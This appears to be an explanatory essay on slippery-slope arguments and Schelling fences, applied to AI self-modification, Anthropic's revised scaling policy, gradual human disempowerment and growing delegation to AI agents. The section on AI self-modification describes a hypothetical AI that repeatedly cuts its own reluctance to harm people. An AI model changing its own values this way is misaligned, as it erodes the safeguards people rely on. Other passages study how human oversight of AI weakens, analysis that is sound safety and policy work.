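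Five pills is a less obvious limit, so Gandhi has to rely more on a commitment to stop there. He could swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The friend is useful because Gandhi, once he is at 95%, would like to replace the oath with a new one at 90%. The possessions must also be worth more to him at that point than the $5 million he could earn from the next five pills, or he will accept their loss and carry on.

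Alexander applies the idea to free speech. He imagines an alien asking why people who are sure the Holocaust happened don't ban Holocaust denial and leave all other speech alone. Alexander answers that people disagree about which opinions deserve protection, so it is easier for them all to defend everyone's speech than to agree on exceptions. Once they allow one exception, nobody can be sure what else the others will defend.

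As a counterexample, he points to parts of Europe that have banned Holocaust denial for years, where he thinks people accept the ban without fearing for their own speech. He suggests that tradition has turned the exception into a new Schelling point, or that the exception is so obvious that nobody else feels threatened. It may also help that the ban concerns a single historical event, so people can tell what it covers. Anyone who opposes an exception because it would lead to others therefore has to explain why people could not defend the new limit as well as they defended the old one.

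Alexander's other example, the rule against shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre, is less reassuring. A reader of the essay pointed out that the phrase comes from a First World War case in which the US Supreme Court upheld an activist's conviction for distributing pamphlets against conscription. The exception was wide enough to cover political protest. American courts have since narrowed it to incitement to imminent lawless action, so people can sometimes restore a limit after a slide.

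### AI systems that change themselves

*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) applies the pill case to an AI system that rewrites itself. The system could make decisions faster if it spent less time checking whether they might hurt people. It is confident that a version with 95% of its present reluctance to hurt people would still never hurt anyone, so it makes the change. The new version reasons the same way about itself, which leaves 90.25% of the original reluctance. Each cut removes 5% of what remains, so reluctance never reaches zero, but it falls to about 36% of the original after 20 rounds and below 10% after 45. The harm might not appear until many versions later, when the system is far more capable.

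A commenter replied that almost any AI system would try to prevent value drift, meaning change over time in what a person, institution or AI system wants. The researcher Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that systems would do this because a system is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions still pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) put the argument into mathematical form and found that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the system anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current goals. If a system judges by its current goals but looks only one version ahead, its values can still shift step by step, as Gandhi's do.

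In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) doubts that capable systems would naturally try to improve themselves. According to the 2018 post, an aligned system would want to avoid drift but might wrongly judge a small change to be safe. A company racing a rival might let it take that risk.

These arguments concern systems that choose their own changes. When a company trains a model, the company makes the changes, and the model's values may shift whether or not the model would have agreed. A steady shift in values across versions from different stages of training would be evidence of value drift, but it would not show that each version endorsed the next change. To test for a slope like Gandhi's, researchers would have to check before each change whether the current version endorsed it.

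*Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) raises a different problem, starting with a change that sounds like an improvement. It criticizes coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they were smarter and more like the people they wished to be. In Armstrong's sequence, a person who wants to be more altruistic extends their concern step by step, far beyond other people. A fixed limit can't stop this shift until someone can say where to put it. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in the comments by imagining an AI that accepts the sequence as an example of a mistake, then asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. Another commenter imagined a person asking the AI for more intelligence in order to answer, and the AI asking which upgrades are safe.

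In 2026, posts on precommitment and on whether AI safety employees should form a union still linked to Alexander's essay. By then, a dispute had begun over an actual commitment made by a company.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and required stronger safeguards for models that crossed them. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model in training became too capable for its existing protection against theft, the company wrote, "we will pause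 training".

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which turned many of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The company explained that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Situation | Policy before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot put the required safeguards in place | It pauses training or withholds the model. | It makes no general promise to pause. |
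| A competitor goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. | It treats the stronger safeguards as recommendations, not promises. |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | The general promise to pause applies. | It delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
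| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | The general promise to pause applies. | It delays until its own safeguards are at least as good. |

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either of the last two situations exists. In April 2026 it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, but that does not commit it to pausing.

The company's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one careful developer paused while the rest went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that the capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. For biological weapons, for example, its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer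 studies had not shown that the risk was high. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy would have required a very costly pause if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgments. When the people bound by a fence must also judge whether they have reached it, a severe penalty for crossing gives them a reason to judge wrongly. Gandhi's case avoids this problem because anyone can count the pills.

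Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was a binding commitment. Mowshowitz thinks breaking the promise makes future agreements harder, between companies and with governments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Even so, they came to view the update more favourably, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, promised regular risk reports and was open about what it would not do.

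By Alexander's standard, the old commitment was a weak fence. Its thresholds were clear on paper but hard to locate in practice. Anthropic could revise the commitment itself, and the commitment already included an exception for cases where competitors were reckless. Anthropic had given outsiders nothing that it would forfeit by moving the thresholds, so it risked only its reputation.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic's values drifted, but its changelog does show a series of smaller steps. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before developing models that needed the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the change that May. Also in May, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. Ruben Bloom, another critic Mowshowitz quotes,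 traces the pattern back to 2022, when employees said that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities.

A slope would produce a series like this, but so would a company correcting impractical rules or responding to its rivals. Karnofsky may not have changed his mind, since he joined the company full-time in 2025 and writes that he never wanted careful developers to slow down when others would not. An institution can therefore shift as Gandhi does without any individual's values changing, because different people make the later decisions.

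### When a fence protects a mistake

Karnofsky objects more broadly that a fixed commitment can bind people to something that turns out to be bad for safety. He thinks it should be hard for a company to abandon a good policy for a bad reason, but that not every revision should be as hard. His critics accept much of this. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. They disagree mostly about how hard it should be to change a commitment, since one that can be dropped freely won't restrain anyone and one that is very hard to change can keep a mistake in place.

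Gandhi's case makes fences look better than they often are, because almost everyone agrees that his original values were right. Commenters on Armstrong's post considered people whose starting values were wrong or immature. One argued that if an AI never adopted values that a person now finds objectionable, a committed racist would stay racist. Another imagined children who notice that adults care more about work and less about play, and who look for a way to prevent the "problem of growing up".

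One proposal was to let the original person argue with the changed one, and to allow the change only if the changed person convinced the original. This permits a change of mind for good reasons, but the changed person might be cleverer and win by manipulation. Another commenter would limit the AI to two or three steps away from a person's present values, and let the person's extrapolated self change the limit later. That brings back Gandhi's problem, because the steps already taken will have shaped the values the extrapolated self uses to decide whether to allow more.

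An outsider can help enforce a limit, as Gandhi's friend could by releasing him from the oath only after hearing a good argument. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In April 2026, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports, but Anthropic did not announce any new power for it to block policy changes.

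## How the ability to stop is lost, in AI autonomy and gradual disempowerment

A step can also take away people's means of resisting later steps, and writers disagree about whether that makes it a slippery slope. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander imagines that people give up their right to privacy and let the government monitor all phone calls, online messages and public places. If officers then stage a military coup, nobody can organise a rebellion in secret. Alexander doubts that a warning about this is a slippery slope argument, and sees it as plain advice to keep tools that are useful against tyranny. Walton, however, makes loss of control part of the definition.

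Alexander's summary at the end of the essay is broader than his doubt, because it includes policies that affect people's "willingness or ability to oppose future policies". His example may explain the difference, since monitoring makes a coup harder to defeat but does not lead anyone step by step towards one. A loss of control is part of a slippery slope when the process that causes it also pushes people towards the next step, as each dose does in Walton's heroin case.

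### Why institutions respond to people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could have both effects on whole societies without a sudden takeover or any AI seeking power. It says that economies, governments and cultures now give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees this, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to run. According to the paper, AI that replaced this work and thought would weaken both kinds of influence. It would also more effectively pursue any harmful results that these systems already reward. Because the systems depend on one another, people's loss of influence in one would spread to the rest. People could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

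In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies supply coffee because people have wages to spend on it. If AI systems did most of the work, the money would go to the systems' owners, and without large-scale redistribution companies would have less reason to make what households want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so workers could move to others, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for those too. In their simple model, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so workers who judged by their pay would get no warning until late.

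An ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful an idea can become. The argument about culture is that such an ideology could outlast its believers if AI systems created and spread it. An early example given is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. What people wrote about Sydney online entered the training data of later models, and users could then draw similar behaviour out of other companies' models with a few lines of text. The case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that it can be dangerous, because the harm was small and people did much of the spreading.

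Governments need people to pay taxes, staff the army and police, and carry out orders they might refuse. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence of what happens when this need weakens. These states fund themselves with oil or similar income, so they can be less responsive to their citizens. AI could provide a government with taxable wealth and do the work of its police and soldiers. Norway found oil and stayed democratic, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such income. But Norway still relies on its citizens' work and taxes, so its example doesn't show what a state that needed neither would do.

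A healthy institution may not be able to repair a failing one, because the repair can turn an economic problem into a political one. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Households can buy coffee again, but they now depend on a state that does not depend on them. The companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, to prevent the government from taxing or restraining them.

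### One delegation, step by step

The company that lets an AI system prepare its payments could, without anyone intending it, lose the ability to stop using the system. At first, a clerk compares each payment with the invoice. After some months without a mistake, the clerk approves most payments at a glance. The managers notice that checking rarely changes anything, so they let the system pay small bills alone, and later large ones. When clerks leave, the company does not replace them, and fewer people train for a job they expect to disappear.

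The company loses its freedom to go back once its rivals adopt the same system and prices fall, as an example with invented figures shows. The company makes 10,000 payments a month, which cost $10 each to process with clerks and $2 each with AI. Before the change, its profit was $50,000 a month. The system saves $80,000, so profit rises to $130,000. At this stage the company could return to clerks and still earn $50,000. Then its rivals adopt the system, and they all cut their prices until the company's profit is back to $50,000. If it returned to clerks now, it would lose $30,000 a month.

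The company can no longer afford to stop using the AI system, because its rivals have cut their prices. The system would still obey an order to stop, and no law forbids the company to give one. If a law required all the companies to use clerks, they could raise their prices and go back, as long as enough people still knew how to do the work.

### Where the thesis fits Walton's scheme

| Walton's premise | What Kulveit and colleagues supply |
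|---|---|
| Initial | Companies, governments and individuals keep deciding whether to give AI systems more work. |
| Sequential | Competition rewards those who delegate more and displaces those who hold back. |
| Indeterminacy | Nobody knows the tipping points, which they list as a question for research. |
| Control | They believe that people can still intervene now. |
| Loss of control | Votes, strikes and spending lose their force, and with them the usual ways of correcting a mistake. |
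| Catastrophic outcome | Humanity loses its influence permanently and may die out. |

The indeterminacy premise fits gradual disempowerment especially well. Benjamin Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) asks how people would know that they were starting to lose their agency.

Walton's conclusion fits gradual disempowerment badly, because it tells one agent not to take a first step. Here there are millions of agents, many of which took early steps years ago, when they let software trade shares and recommend products. A company that refuses to go further hardly changes the outcome if its rivals carry on, so under the probability test the risk it adds is close to zero, even if the combined risk from all companies is large. The thesis therefore gives a single company little reason to keep its clerks, but it gives governments a reason to agree on common limits.

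Kulveit and colleagues propose limits of this kind, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue, but expect them to work mostly as stopgaps. The more value people give up under a limit, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind the others.

"Gradual Disempowerment" never calls its thesis a slippery slope. It comes closest when it quotes the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who compares the build-up of AI risks to a boiling frog, which supposedly stays in the pot because the water warms slowly. Volokh's definition suits the thesis better than Walton's in one respect, since it concerns what a decision leads other people to do, and each company that delegates to AI puts pressure on its rivals to follow.

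### Objections to the premises

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan gave a reason to doubt the sequential premise. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change, and they urge governments to reform institutions in the meantime. A defender of the thesis can answer that it does not require speed, and that competition also acts on the institutions that are supposed to adapt. For example, a ministry that receives many AI-written applications may adapt by using AI to read them. The objection still matters, because a slower process gives people more chances to notice a problem while they can act on it.

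Others object that most people already have little control over governments and markets. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that these systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and they acknowledge that states have seized property and taken away rights. Their best reply is that even dictators have needed workers and soldiers. Being needed has been almost the only leverage of people without a vote, so they would lose the most if rulers stopped needing them.

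The loss of control premise seems weaker if developers can build AI systems that accept correction, because people could then reverse any delegation they regretted. But in the payments example, the company is stuck even though its system is perfectly obedient. Obedient AI removes the obstacle of the system's own resistance, but competition and lost skills remain. It might also help with both problems, for instance by training new clerks or checking that every company kept to an agreement, if the people in charge of it wanted that.

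Matthew Barnett argues that a peaceful disempowerment could be good. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, and describe a milder version in which people grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks towards nothing. They still count this as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. Someone who values self-government only for its results may disagree, but should still worry that a good arrangement might later turn bad, when nobody would have the power to change it.

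### What people have delegated so far

Anthropic's Claude usage records provide some evidence about the early steps. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to search 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe type was potential to distort beliefs, found in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Counting moderate and severe cases of all three types, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

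Some users asked the chatbot to write complete messages to a partner, sent them word for word, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had taken such actions against their values in 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message may not come back and tell the chatbot.

Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average, so training models on approval could make such conversations more common. They did become more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Within a single conversation, users who delegated personal decisions usually did so at a steady level, although a substantial number delegated more as the conversation went on. The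 study could not follow individuals across months, where a slope would be easier to see.

Software developers have delegated more to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, though that threshold later fell somewhat. The typical stretch stayed near 45 seconds.

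The longest stretches grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that trust or ambition was growing as well as capability. But people who reach 750 sessions may have been more eager to delegate from the start. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so they had partly replaced one kind of supervision with another.

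In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking for approval by default on its Pro, Max and Team plans and let an automated check block risky actions instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of requests. Most requests were probably safe, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

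Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people use it for longer tasks, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. Still, the result makes the change look sensible, and it also shows how a slippery slope can work. Repeated approval made people worse at reviewing, and their poor reviewing was then a reason to stop asking them. The clerk in the payments example could stop being asked to check payments in the same way, with every manager making a defensible choice.

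None of this delegation is irreversible yet. A Claude Code user can restore manual approval with a keystroke. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 actions by agents built on its models, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But the 0.8% figure describes single actions, and a company can lose the ability to take work back from AI even if every action is reversible. To measure that loss, researchers would have to find out how long an organisation would need to do the work without AI, and at what cost. Anthropic would be an interesting case, since it said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

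### The dispute of November 2026

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. Critics said this would start a slippery slope to forfeiting free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society.

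The argument for delegating decisions to AI offers a reason why one handover could lead to another, which the critics could have used. Its supporters say that once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer, people should drive far less. If AI then proves better at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to hand over those decisions starts to seem unethical too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

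The belief that the handover will happen anyway could also help cause it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this belief a "silent consensus" and says people hold it because the outcome seems inevitable, not because they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but could not "see any other option". Someone who thinks the handover is certain has no reason to refuse the steps that lead to it, and if enough people reason this way, they help to make it happen.

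Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern society but sees clear benefits in letting it complete many tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that Amodei would slow or stop some uses of AI, including those that threaten severe job losses and those in which AI builds its successors without enough human supervision.

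Amodei's line between tasks and government clearly puts driving a car on one side and replacing a parliament on the other. But a hospital's AI system that decides who receives a donated liver both completes a life-critical task and exercises power over patients. Systems that choose which benefit claims to investigate or where the police should patrol also perform tasks and exercise power. Amodei's own exceptions concern tasks too, so he evidently does not think every task is safe to leave to AI.

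Government also consists largely of tasks. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who keep the formal power to decide but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In this scenario, nobody votes to let AI govern, so nobody notices when it starts to. Requiring a human to sign each decision would not help much if officials reviewed decisions the way the testers reviewed commands.

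On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This avoids having to separate tasks from government, but developers would need a way to measure the gap in capability, and their rivals would have to accept the same limit.

Amodei's line would be more likely to hold if lawmakers listed the decisions that count as government and required officials to remain able to make them. A hospital could have its doctors allocate some livers without seeing the system's recommendation, then compare the results. This would keep the doctors in practice and show whether they could still take the work back. It would also take time, and more patients might die if the system was better than the doctors, so pressure on the hospital to drop the exercise would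 grow as the system improved.
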